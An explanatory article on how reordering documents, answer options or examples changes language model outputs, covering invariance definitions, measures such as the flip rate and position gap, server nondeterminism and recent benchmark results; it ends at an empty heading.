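# How the order of inputs changes what language models say, and why this undermines summaries of document collections

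## What it means for order not to matter, and how to test it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. People use these models to summarize collections of documents: the reviews of a film, the clinical trials of a drug, a week of news reports about one event. The model has to receive the documents in some order, and that order is often arbitrary. It may be alphabetical, or it may be the order in which a database returned the files or someone saved them. Researchers have found that rearranging the same documents can change the output, sometimes only in its wording and sometimes in its conclusion. The same happens when a model picks from a list of answer options or ranks candidates. Order sensitivity is any change in a model's output that results from rearranging its inputs, whether or not the changes follow a pattern.

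### How a collection becomes one sequence

The text that a user sends to a model is the prompt. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model processes these tokens as one numbered sequence. A person with 20 trial reports can spread them over a table. A person who wants a model to work on them must join them end to end, usually with an instruction before or after and a marker between one report and the next. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, write this step, in slightly different letters, as

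$$x_\pi = \phi\big(q,\ d_{\pi(1)},\ d_{\pi(2)},\ \dots,\ d_{\pi(n)}\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question or instruction, $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the documents, and $\phi$ is the function that arranges them all in a sequence. The permutation $\pi$ is one particular ordering of the inputs. The model receives only $x_\pi$, which doesn't indicate whether the order is accidental or intended unless someone adds a note to the prompt.

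Three documents can be arranged in 6 orders, ten in 3,628,800, and twenty in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. Whoever assembles the prompt uses one of these orders, usually without thinking about it.

Multi-document summarisation is the task of producing one short text from several documents on the same subject. For some collections, such as five reports of the same flood, the job is mainly to select and merge overlapping content. For others, the summary must also balance differing opinions or results. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) call this synthesis in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, which studies film reviews and clinical trials. They assign each document a hidden value, such as how favourable a review is, and ask that the summary convey an aggregate of those values. For both tasks, they take the aggregate to be an average, possibly a weighted one. An average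 doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so ratings of 2, 5 and 3 have the same mean in any order.

### Permutation invariance

Mathematicians call a function permutation invariant if rearranging its inputs leaves its output unchanged. *Deep Sets* (2017), a paper on machine learning with sets as inputs, states the condition for any permutation $\pi$ in essentially this form:

$$f(d_1, \dots, d_n) = f\big(d_{\pi(1)}, \dots, d_{\pi(n)}\big)$$

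The paper also argues that, roughly speaking, every function with this property has the form $\rho\big(\sum_i \phi(d_i)\big)$, where this $\phi$ transforms each item on its own and $\rho$ transforms the sum of the results. A film's average rating works this way.

For a language model, the requirement that order not matter can be more or less strict. The strictest version requires every possible output $y$ to have the same probability under any two arrangements of the prompt, which Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Order Fairness* as $P(y \mid q_\pi) = P(y \mid q_{\pi'})$. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) study models that choose from a list of options and concentrate on a weaker, more practical requirement, that the chosen option stay the same. A model that gives an option 90% probability in one order and 60% in another fails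 the strict test but passes the weaker one.

Neither version suits summaries, because a text of several hundred tokens will rarely be identical when the inputs are reordered. DeYoung and colleagues measure one property of the summary, such as how favourable it is to the film, and require that property to stay the same. If $g$ measures the property, the requirement is $g(f(x_\pi)) = g(f(x_{\pi'}))$. Li and colleagues use a still looser condition, that the model's average score over a set of questions should be about the same in every order. A worked example below shows that this condition can hold perfectly even when every answer changes.

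Few readers would mind if reordering the inputs changed "critics disliked the film" to "most reviewers panned it", but they would mind if it became "critics were divided". An intermediate case is a summary that keeps its verdict but drops a side effect or a dissenting review. A test that counts every altered sentence as a failure will therefore exaggerate the problem, possibly by a lot. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026), an audit of models that process both text and images, counted changes in free-form answers twice, once by comparing the raw text and once by having another model judge whether the answer had really changed. The judged figure was 10 to 90 percentage points lower, depending on the model and test set.

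Position bias is only one form of order sensitivity. It is a systematic advantage or disadvantage for material at a given place in the input, usually called primacy when it favours the first inputs and recency when it favours the last. A user who knew that a model had a consistent recency bias could allow for it. But order can also change a model's conclusions without a consistent pattern. Moving one review from third place to ninth may make one film's summary more favourable and another's less favourable, and then no correction for position will help.

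### When the demand is fair

Probability theory gives a reason to want invariance for some inputs. Suppose that a treatment either works ($H$) or does not ($\neg H$), and that each trial's result $e_i$ depends only on which of these is true and not on the results of the other trials. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after $n$ trials as

$$\frac{P(H \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\neg H \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid H)}{P(e_i \mid \neg H)}$$

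The trials enter as a product, so their order does not change the result. Sarnoff (2025) states the condition slightly more narrowly in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, an economics experiment on how people revise their beliefs. If pieces of evidence are independent given the truth and come from the same distribution, their order of arrival should not affect the final belief.

Real collections meet this condition only roughly. Critics read one another, and research teams design new trials based on earlier ones. But those dependencies are in the documents and their dates, so shuffling the documents does not change them. It is therefore reasonable to demand that order not matter for a set of reviews, a set of trials, or the options in a multiple-choice question, where the letters A to D are only labels.

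Requiring the same answer for every input order is not always reasonable. In a conversation, the reply "no, the other one" makes sense only after the message it answers. In a chronology, a later casualty figure replaces an earlier one, so shuffling news reports loses information unless every report is dated. Search engines rank results by estimated relevance, so a model that gives extra weight to the top results may be using a genuine signal. Test questions can also refer to positions, as in "what changes between the first picture and the third?". Paruchuri and colleagues had to set aside 52 of the 70 items they had drawn from one collection of image questions because they contained such references, and keeping them would have counted correct behaviour as a fault.

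A summariser can pass an order test and still be bad. For example, a program that prints "reviews were mixed" for every film passes because its output never changes. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also ask that the summary become more favourable when someone removes most of the negative reviews. Chu and colleagues similarly warn that training can make a model more consistent by leading it to give the same wrong answer in every order.

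### The case against an order-dependent conclusion

People ask for a summary because they have not read the collection, so they are badly placed to notice when the two disagree. Suppose a model summarizes a set of trial reports and concludes that a treatment works, but given the same reports in a different order, it concludes that the treatment has no clear effect. The evidence is the same, so something else must explain the difference. If the difference comes from an arbitrary order, a reader who accepts either conclusion has learned something that is not in the evidence. Readers can't detect this from a single summary, since it can sound equally confident either way.

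Only experiments can show how much order sensitivity matters. It is a serious problem when reordering the documents changes a summary's conclusion, but a minor one when only the phrasing changes. The conclusion must also change more than it would if the model were rerun with the documents in the same order. These changes may often occur in collections where the evidence is almost evenly split. An accurate summary of such a collection would say that the evidence is split, so a firm verdict either way overstates the evidence, even if either could be defended.

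### Human readers show order effects too

A fair objection is that people are no better at ignoring order. Psychologists have documented order effects in human judgement for decades. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* lists juror decisions, persuasion and the formation of stereotypes among the areas where they occur.

*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, 2022) shows that the order of evidence can affect what people conclude. Participants knew that a hidden box held either mostly blue or mostly green beads, and they knew the proportions. They watched eight beads come out one at a time, and estimated the probability that the box was the blue or the green one before the first bead and after each one. The researchers paired sequences that had the same beads in reverse order. An ideal reasoner would end both sequences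 in a pair with the same belief, but the 151 participants in the first study were, on average, more confident of the right box when the beads that favoured it came late.

The researchers describe this with a modified form of Bayes' rule:

$$\text{logit}(\text{posterior}) = \omega_1 \cdot \text{logit}(\text{prior}) + \omega_2 \cdot \text{logit}(\text{likelihood})$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, the prior is the belief before the newest bead, and the likelihood is the evidence from that bead. Old and new beads count equally when $\omega_1 = 1$, but when $\omega_1$ is smaller, each new bead reduces the influence of all the earlier ones. At 0.88, the value the researchers used in their simulations, the first of eight beads has $0.88^7$, or about 41%, of the weight of the last.

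Not everyone shows the effect. When Sarnoff's experiment used four signals instead of eight, only a quarter to a third of participants showed any dependence on order. Those participants' stated beliefs, however, were 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the one signal that conflicted with the rest came last. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) likewise found that, even after training, participants showed a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, which is also when readers most need a synthesis.

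Human readers are sensitive to order too, so an office that replaces one hurried reader with a model may lose nothing by it. But that doesn't make order sensitivity a sound way to read evidence. In the bead experiment, order dependence counts as a departure from the ideal because the evidence was identical, and the same reasoning applies to a model.

In the bead task, recency appeared even though the screen kept a record of every bead drawn, so being able to turn back through a pile of documents may protect readers less than one might expect. A better reason for caution in applying the bead result to document review is that careful reviewers have procedures against order effects. In a systematic review, a formal survey of all the trials on a question, reviewers can extract each trial's result into a table and compute a weighted average, which doesn't depend on the order in which they read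 the trials. Errors also partly cancel when ten people read a pile in ten different orders, whereas one model summary made from a single order can spread the same errors to thousands of readers.

Order effects are easier to test in models than in people, because a researcher can give a model the same documents a hundred times, in a hundred orders, with no memory of earlier attempts.

### Measuring the effect

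A test needs a set of items (questions or collections), several arrangements of each, and a rule for comparing the outputs. A long list has too many arrangements ($n!$) to run them all, so researchers sample. Liu and colleagues use a Latin square, a set of $n$ arrangements in which each of the $n$ options appears in each position exactly once. Random shuffles are the common alternative. Either sample can miss an arrangement that would have changed the answer, so the results tend to understate sensitivity to order.

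The position gap suits tasks in which one item in the input holds the key. The tester moves that item, for example the correct option or the one document that contains the answer, from place to place and records the average score $a_k$ for each place $k$. The gap is the difference between the best place and the worst:

$$\text{gap} = \max_k a_k - \min_k a_k$$

If a model scores 80% when the correct option is first, 74% when it is second, 71% when it is third and 79% when it is fourth, the gap between the best and worst positions is 9 points. The model must therefore answer at least 9% of the questions correctly when the correct option is first but incorrectly when it is third. The true share may be far higher, because answers that change from wrong to right offset some of those that change from right to wrong.

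The extreme case needs only two questions, each with two options:

| | Correct option listed first | Correct option listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | wrong |
| Question 2 | wrong | right |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% |

On question 1 the model picks whichever option comes first, and on question 2 whichever comes second. Its average score is 50% in both orders, a gap of 0, so it is perfectly invariant by Li and colleagues' condition on average scores, even though both answers changed with the order. A benchmark score can therefore stay the same while every answer changes, and a stable average doesn't help a user who asks one question in one order.

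Flip rate counts the changes directly. For $N$ items, each run in $K$ orderings, let $y_{i,k}$ be the answer to item $i$ under ordering $k$. Paruchuri and colleagues define the flip rate as the share of items with more than one distinct answer:

$$F_K = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,\big|\{y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,K}\}\big| > 1\,\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if any of the $K$ answers differ and 0 if they all agree. Answers to multiple-choice questions should be compared by the content of the chosen options, not their letters, because shuffling changes the letters. In the two-question example, the flip rate is 100%. Liu and colleagues' worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right in every order, also reveals the problem, since it is 0% while average accuracy is 50%.

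The flip rate has an awkward feature, which is that it rises with $K$. More orderings give more chances to find a disagreement and can never remove one. Suppose a model's answer to every question is one of two, and that each ordering independently has a 10% chance of producing the less common one. All $K$ answers agree with probability $0.9^K + 0.1^K$, so the expected flip rate is

$$F_K = 1 - 0.9^K - 0.1^K$$

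| Orderings per item ($K$) | Flip rate (any disagreement) | Pairwise flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 27% | 18% |
| 6 | 47% | 18% |
| 8 | 57% | 18% |

The model is the same in every row, but a study with two orderings per item would report 18% and a study with six would report 47%. A reader comparing them would wrongly infer that one model was far less stable than the other. Any-disagreement flip rates are comparable only at the same $K$. The last column gives the pairwise flip rate, which Liu and colleagues prefer. It is the fraction of pairs of orderings that disagree, and its expected value here is $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 18%, however many orderings one runs. The pairwise rate estimates how likely two users with different arrangements are to get different answers, while the any-disagreement rate estimates how many items can be made to change at all.

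Neither the gap nor the flip rate fits a summary whose relevant property is a matter of degree, such as how favourable it is to a film. Here DeYoung and colleagues look at the spread around the mean for each collection. They generate a summary for every ordering, score its sentiment $s_{i,k}$, and subtract the average $\bar{s}_i$ of all the summaries of that same film. They then pool the differences from all the films into one distribution, which would collapse to zero for an invariant model. Its standard deviation gives a single figure:

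$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{NK} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(s_{i,k} - \bar{s}_i\big)^2}$$

Subtracting each film's mean score keeps differences between films out of the result. Suppose two orderings give a good film scores of 0.80 and 0.60, and a bad film scores of 0.30 and 0.10. Every score is 0.10 from its film's mean, so the spread is 0.10. Without the subtraction, the spread would be 0.27, mostly because one film is better than the other.

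For a yes/no conclusion, such as whether a treatment has a significant effect, the corresponding measure is entropy. If a fraction $p$ of the orderings yields "yes", the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when all orderings agree and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they divide evenly between two conclusions. If 70 of 100 orderings lead to the conclusion that a treatment works, the entropy is $0.7 \times 0.515 + 0.3 \times 1.737$, or 0.88 bits, which is close to the maximum even though the orderings favour one side by more than two to one. Entropy rises steeply as orderings begin to disagree and levels off near an even split, so a 90 to 10 division already gives 0.47 bits. The underlying fraction is often easier to interpret. With a 70 to 30 division, a user who supplies the inputs in one arbitrary order has a 30% chance of receiving the minority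 conclusion. Entropy also doesn't show which conclusion is correct, since it is 0.88 bits whether the 70 orderings are right or wrong.

A test that samples only a few orderings can miss a conclusion that appears only rarely. If 3% of all orderings would reverse the verdict, a test with ten random orderings has a 74% chance of finding no reversal.

### The noise floor

All of these measures assume that the change in order caused the change in output, but the output can change even when the prompt stays the same. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the next token is chosen. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same text. On ordinary servers it often does not. Anthropic's *Method* page on temperature, in its developer documentation,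 states that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at 0.

In a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines reported sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open Qwen model at temperature 0 and getting 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

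The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on how the machine groups the numbers. In the post's example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch varies with how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Usually the differences are too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though the calculations ran somewhat slower.

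Most users do not have such a system, so a tester has to measure the noise. The noise floor is how often the output changes when the same input runs again in the same order. Paruchuri and colleagues, for instance, included such a control in their audit, running one fixed ordering as many times as there were shuffled ones and subtracting:

$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = F_K^{\text{shuffled}} - F_K^{\text{same order}}$$

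Suppose the 10% chance of a minority answer in the example comes entirely from the server. Six runs in six different orders will then disagree on 47% of the items, but so will six runs in the same order, so the difference is zero. A study without the same-order runs would wrongly attribute the 47% flip rate to order.

A model's outputs can vary substantially even when the input stays the same. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats with altered inputs at temperature 0 for two small models of an older generation. Under exact repetition, the share of distinct outputs was about 24% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. With altered inputs, it rose to 57% and 27%. The alterations clearly had an effect, but the second pair of figures alone would overstate it, because they include variation that occurs without any alteration.

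The length of the output also affects how much repeated runs vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that variation in token probabilities is negligible where a probability is near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. It also found that shorter answers vary less because fewer tokens are exposed to this variation. A 300-word summary therefore has many more chances to diverge than a single-letter answer, so the floor for a multiple-choice test can't be used for a summary. Counting the texts that changed doesn't show how often their conclusions changed, so testers should score the repeats with the same measure they apply to the shuffled runs.

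The subtraction gives only an estimate. Paruchuri and colleagues point out that it does not show which individual flips are due to order and which to noise, and that the result can be negative where noise dominates. If same-order runs already disagree on 90% of items, order can add at most 10 points, however strong its influence. For the spread of a graded property, one should subtract the squares of the standard deviations, because variances from independent sources add, unlike standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.10 across shuffled runs and 0.06 across repeats, the spread due to order is $\sqrt{0.0100 - 0.0036}$, or 0.08.

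A summary's verdict may have depended on the order of the documents or on how busy the server was. Neither is evidence about the treatment or the film, so the distinction doesn't matter to someone reading a single summary, but it does matter to anyone trying to fix the problem. Running the same prompt many times and taking the most common conclusion will reduce server noise, but it won't remove any bias caused by the order of the documents, because that order is the same in every run.

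## Multiple-choice options and retrieved documents

Order effects are easiest to measure when every question has one correct answer, because software can then score thousands of outputs. Researchers do this with multiple-choice questions by rearranging the options, and with factual questions about a set of passages by rearranging the passages. The passage test resembles retrieval-augmented generation, a common commercial system in which a search program finds text relevant to a user's question and inserts it into the prompt.

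### Early findings, 2022 to 2024

Few-shot prompts include a few solved examples to show the model what to do. In 2022 Lu and colleagues reported that the order of these examples affects the answers. In 2024 Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported the same for multiple-choice options, as did Zheng and colleagues. Chen and colleagues reported it for the premises of reasoning problems. Paruchuri and colleagues cite these studies as the starting point for their audit. The models tested in these earlier studies are now several generations old.

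For documents, the starting point is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, whose design later studies still copy. The model receives a question along with 10 or 20 passages, one of which contains the answer. The others look relevant because they came up in a Wikipedia search for the same question. When the researchers moved the answer passage, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. Li and colleagues put the loss at more than 20 percentage points for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period. A post titled *lost in the middle replicates* reports a similar dip for a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, though its author thought the curve looked more like a Nike swoosh than a U.

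### Moving the correct answer from place to place

Li and colleagues ran both kinds of test on newer models in 2026. For multiple choice they used MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They made A the correct option for every question and scored the model, then did the same with B, C and D. The models ranged in size from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and included GPT-5.2. Each model answered under four styles of prompt: directly, after five solved examples, after the instruction "Let's think step by step", and after five examples that included the reasoning.

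The table gives the position gap for each style, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Five examples | Step by step | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
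| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Qwen3-1.7B's score fell by 56.9 points when the correct option moved from A to B. Without the examples, the gap was 15.3 points, so most of the effect seems to come from the examples rather than from a fixed preference in the model. Li and colleagues point out that the correct answers in such examples may not be spread evenly over the letters. *ABCD* (2026) supports this explanation with a test set made of random words, in which no option is right on its merits. Models' choices still depended partly on which letters were correct in the examples. Someone who writes a prompt can therefore create a position bias without noticing.

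Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. Their smallest model has the largest average gap over the four prompt styles, at 20.7 points, while no other model averages more than 8.2. Among the rest, the trend is weak. Qwen3-32B averages 3.8 points, GPT-5.2 averages 4.4, and Qwen3-235B, with about seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, averages 6.6. Asking for reasoning had a more consistent effect than size, although GPT-5.2 had its largest gap when the prompt gave examples that included reasoning.

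The gaps were often much larger outside English. Li and colleagues tested Spanish, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese with translated questions, 25 from each subject, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2's gap rose from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.9 to 29.5 in Arabic, and Qwen3-30B's from 3.4 to 27.5 in Japanese. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed at or below 3.4 points in every language, but a model that passes an order test in English may still fail it badly in another language.

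Li and colleagues ran the document test in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, with 500 questions per language. Each prompt had 20 passages, with the answer in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. The gaps between positions were smaller than in the multiple-choice test. In English they ran from 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, and the largest in any language was 9.8, for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish. Most models still had a U-shaped curve, but it was much shallower. In the multiple-choice test, by contrast, models generally did best when the correct option came first.

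The measured middle-of-the-context problem shrank from over 20 points with GPT-3.5 to about 2 with GPT-5.2, but some of that improvement may come from an easier test. In the 2023 design, the wrong passages came from a search for the same question, whereas Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from the dataset, so most were probably unrelated to the question. Finding one relevant passage among 19 unrelated ones is not very hard. Other evidence does suggest that simple lookup has improved a great deal. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, a paper from Google, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer simple factual questions accurately wherever the relevant document was, even in inputs close to the maximum length. Smaller models still do worse when the relevant passage is in the middle, and *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) presents a training method to reduce this effect in models of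 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that for over 60% of queries, the top ten search results included at least one highly distracting passage. A poor position weakens the influence of a distracting passage as well as a relevant one, so the two effects tend to offset each other. In realistic conditions, position bias made only a marginal difference to accuracy, and arranging passages to suit the model's preferences worked no better than shuffling them at random. This is reassuring for someone who runs a search service and cares about average accuracy, but less so for someone with a single question, because the order could still change that one answer.

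### Counting the answers that change

Paruchuri and colleagues counted changed answers directly. In May 2026 they ran 18 models on 12 datasets, in more than 400,000 trials. They reordered answer options, short evidence passages, ranked search results, sets of images, and mixtures of text and images. They ran each item in six different orders where that many existed, and gave every model the same arrangements. The table shows the flip rates over the six runs, in percent, for some of the models.

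| Model | Options | Passages | Ranked documents | Images | Mixed text and images | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 26 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 20 | 13 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 28 | 33 | 21 | 30 | 26 |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23 | 40 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 31 |
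| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27 | 34 | 29 | 26 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79 | 72 | 41 | 35 | 84 | 62 |
| Mean of all 18 models | 36 | 41 | 26 | 24 | 50 | 35 |

All 18 models changed some of their answers when the inputs were reordered. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so least often, on about 13% of items. The average across all models ranged from 24% of items for sets of images to 50% for mixed inputs.

Which model is steadiest also depends on the type of input. ChatGPT 5.5 was the steadiest when answer options moved, changing its answer on 9% of items, but it changed its answer on 26% when the ranked documents moved, compared with 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Buyers choosing a model to read documents would therefore learn little from its score on a multiple-choice order test.

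Several features of the study's design raise or lower the figures. Some items had only two ranked documents, which can appear in only two orders, so the ranked-documents column may understate sensitivity compared with the others. For passages and ranked documents, the researchers compared short answers as text strings after some standardisation, so a change of wording could count as a change of answer. Another model judged the mixed-input answers. In one check on the Gemini models, using a dataset with short known answers, the rate based on the model's judgments was 5 to 11 points higher than the rate based on direct comparison with the correct answers. The researchers also kept questions whose answer might not be in the evidence, as happens in real searches. A model has to guess on those questions, so its answers change easily.

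Order seems to matter most where the content doesn't determine the answer. Paruchuri and colleagues tested the two Gemini models on lists of tools, programs that a model can choose to run. When the user's request clearly matched one tool, reordering the tool descriptions never changed the choice in 1,200 trials. On a harder set, reordering changed the choice on more than half the items. A collection of conflicting reviews or trials is more like the harder set, since no single document determines the verdict.

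Models' stated confidence understated how often their answers changed when the evidence was reordered. The researchers gave seven models medical questions and asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 as the evidence arrived. They took a confidence of 0.9 to imply a 10% risk that the answer would change. By that standard all seven were overconfident, by 9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. The standard is somewhat harsh, because an answer has more chances to change across six orderings than to be wrong in a single run.

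### What remains after subtracting the noise

Paruchuri and colleagues ran their same-order control on the two Gemini models, at temperature 0. These are the flip rates for the two medical datasets:

| Input | Model | Same order | Different orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical evidence passages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| Medical evidence passages | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% | 6 points |
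| Medical images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| Medical images | Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% | 4 points |

On medical passages, Gemini 3 Flash changed its answers to 15% of questions even when the order stayed the same, and reordering added only 6 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the researchers attribute between 51% and 75% of flips to order. Order has an effect in all these tests, but for these strong models it is much smaller than the raw flip rates suggest.

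The control covers little of the audit. The researchers ran it on 12 combinations of model and dataset and reported 8. They left two of those 8 out of the clean comparison, both using the image collection in which most questions refer to positions. The estimate therefore comes from six combinations, all with Gemini models. The samples are also small. With 150 medical questions, the margin of error on a flip rate is about 8 points either way, roughly the size of the differences in the table. The difference between two rates may be more precise, because both come from the same questions, but the researchers give no interval for it.

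Paruchuri and colleagues could not set the temperature to 0 for the other four commercial models, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces reject that setting for them. A rougher check covers all six commercial models. The researchers repeated each call three times and found that the repeats disagreed in 6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7, 29% for ChatGPT 5.5 and 31% for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. When they used the majority answer of the three repeats for each ordering, the flip rates changed by no more than 4 percentage points. Majority voting should have removed many of the flips if noise had caused most of them, so this is fairly good evidence that order matters for these models too. The 12 open models ran on the researchers' own hardware and always chose the most probable token. That should keep the noise low, so order probably accounts for a larger share of their high flip rates.

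Raising the temperature makes the effect of order harder to see. In a wider set of Gemini tests, the excess due to order was about 5 points for options and passages at temperature 0, but averaged only 1 to 2 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, because repeated runs already disagreed so often. Another estimate, based on how much accuracy varied between orderings, fell much less, so the order effect probably persists at ordinary temperature settings.

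### Labels and solved examples

In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also repeated runs for every model they tested. They gave ten models from seven providers 200 sentences from film reviews to rate on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, with 25 solved examples in the prompt. They reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant very positive instead of very negative, and converted the answers back to the original scale before comparing them. In separate tests, they arranged the examples in four different orders, or placed them after the sentence or on both sides of it instead of before it.

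At temperature 0, reversing the numbers changed between 8.5% of ratings (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick). Reordering the examples changed between 10% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 33% (Llama 4 Maverick). The largest effect came from putting the examples after the sentence, which changed 61.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings and lowered its accuracy by 26 points. Wang and colleagues attribute all these changes to position because they consider temperature 0 deterministic. The Thinking Machines experiment showed that it often isn't on commercial servers, so the figures contain an unknown amount of noise.

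Their test at temperature 0.7 is better evidence. The researchers ran the same prompt twice and compared how often the ratings changed with how often they changed when the numbering was reversed. GPT-5.4 changed 5% of its ratings on repetition and 10% on reversal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed none on repetition and 10.5% on reversal. The difference was statistically significant for six of the ten models. For the other four, including DeepSeek V4 Pro at 16% and 21%, chance could explain the difference. This control applies only to the numbering. Also, people usually give higher numbers to better things, so a model may make mistakes simply because the reversed scale is unfamiliar.

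So Lu and colleagues' result on the order of examples probably still holds for recent models, though nobody has measured how much of the 10% to 33% is noise. The effect of order also depends on the task. On the two Gemini models, Paruchuri and colleagues found that reordering the examples changed at most 0.5% of answers to school mathematics problems but 32% to 54% of answers to programming problems. They suggest this is because a mathematics problem has one right answer, while many different programs can be correct.

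### Reconciling small gaps with frequent flips

Li and colleagues report gaps of a few points for the best models, while Paruchuri and colleagues found that commercial models changed their answers on 13% to 31% of items. The studies used different models, questions and languages, but much of the disagreement comes from what they measured, since individual answers can change even when the average for each position barely does.

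*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares eight models' answers to 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with the options in their original order and shuffled. Each model's accuracy barely changed, but results changed on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the leading models and 25% to 30% for the small ones. Accuracy stayed stable because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The paper attributes the changes to random variation rather than position, but without repeated runs in the same order, it can't separate random variation from an order effect that differs from question to question.

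In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) come closer to making that separation. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, in eight orders each. They read the probabilities of the letters A to D instead of generating text, which removes the randomness of sampling. The models had only a mild preference for particular letters. Spreading the choices evenly across the four positions would require moving 15% of them for the smaller model and 7% for the larger. But any two orders from different groups led to different answers on 42% of questions for the smaller model and 28% for the larger, and over all eight orders the answer changed at least once on 77% and 55% of questions, respectively. A preference for certain positions therefore does not explain most of this instability.

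Small samples blur the comparison further. Even without any position bias, the best of five average scores will be higher than the worst, so chance alone produces a gap. Suppose that a share $d$ of questions is right with the answer passage in one place and wrong with it in another, at random and equally often in each direction. With $N$ questions, each average score then has a standard deviation from this cause of

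$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2N}}$$

With $N = 500$ and $d = 0.10$, the standard deviation is 1 point. The highest of five such scores exceeds the lowest by about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so the expected gap is 2.3 points. GPT-5.2's gap on English documents was 2.1 points. This gap is equally compatible with no position bias and with one question in ten changing between right and wrong whenever the answer passage moves.

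The flip rate also depends on how many orderings are tested. If an answer changes at all over six orderings, at least 5 of the 15 possible pairs of orderings disagree. If the model alternates between only two answers, at most 9 of the 15 disagree. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean flip rate of 13.4%, two users with different orderings would therefore get different answers between 4.5% and 8% of the time, or somewhat more often if some items drew three or more answers. That range is much closer to the small figures from the other studies, and part of the disagreement is noise.

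Neither measure can replace the other. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compares several methods for reducing order sensitivity in multiple-choice tests and finds that these methods, including one whose answers cannot depend on position, do not reliably improve accuracy.

### High scores can hide the effect

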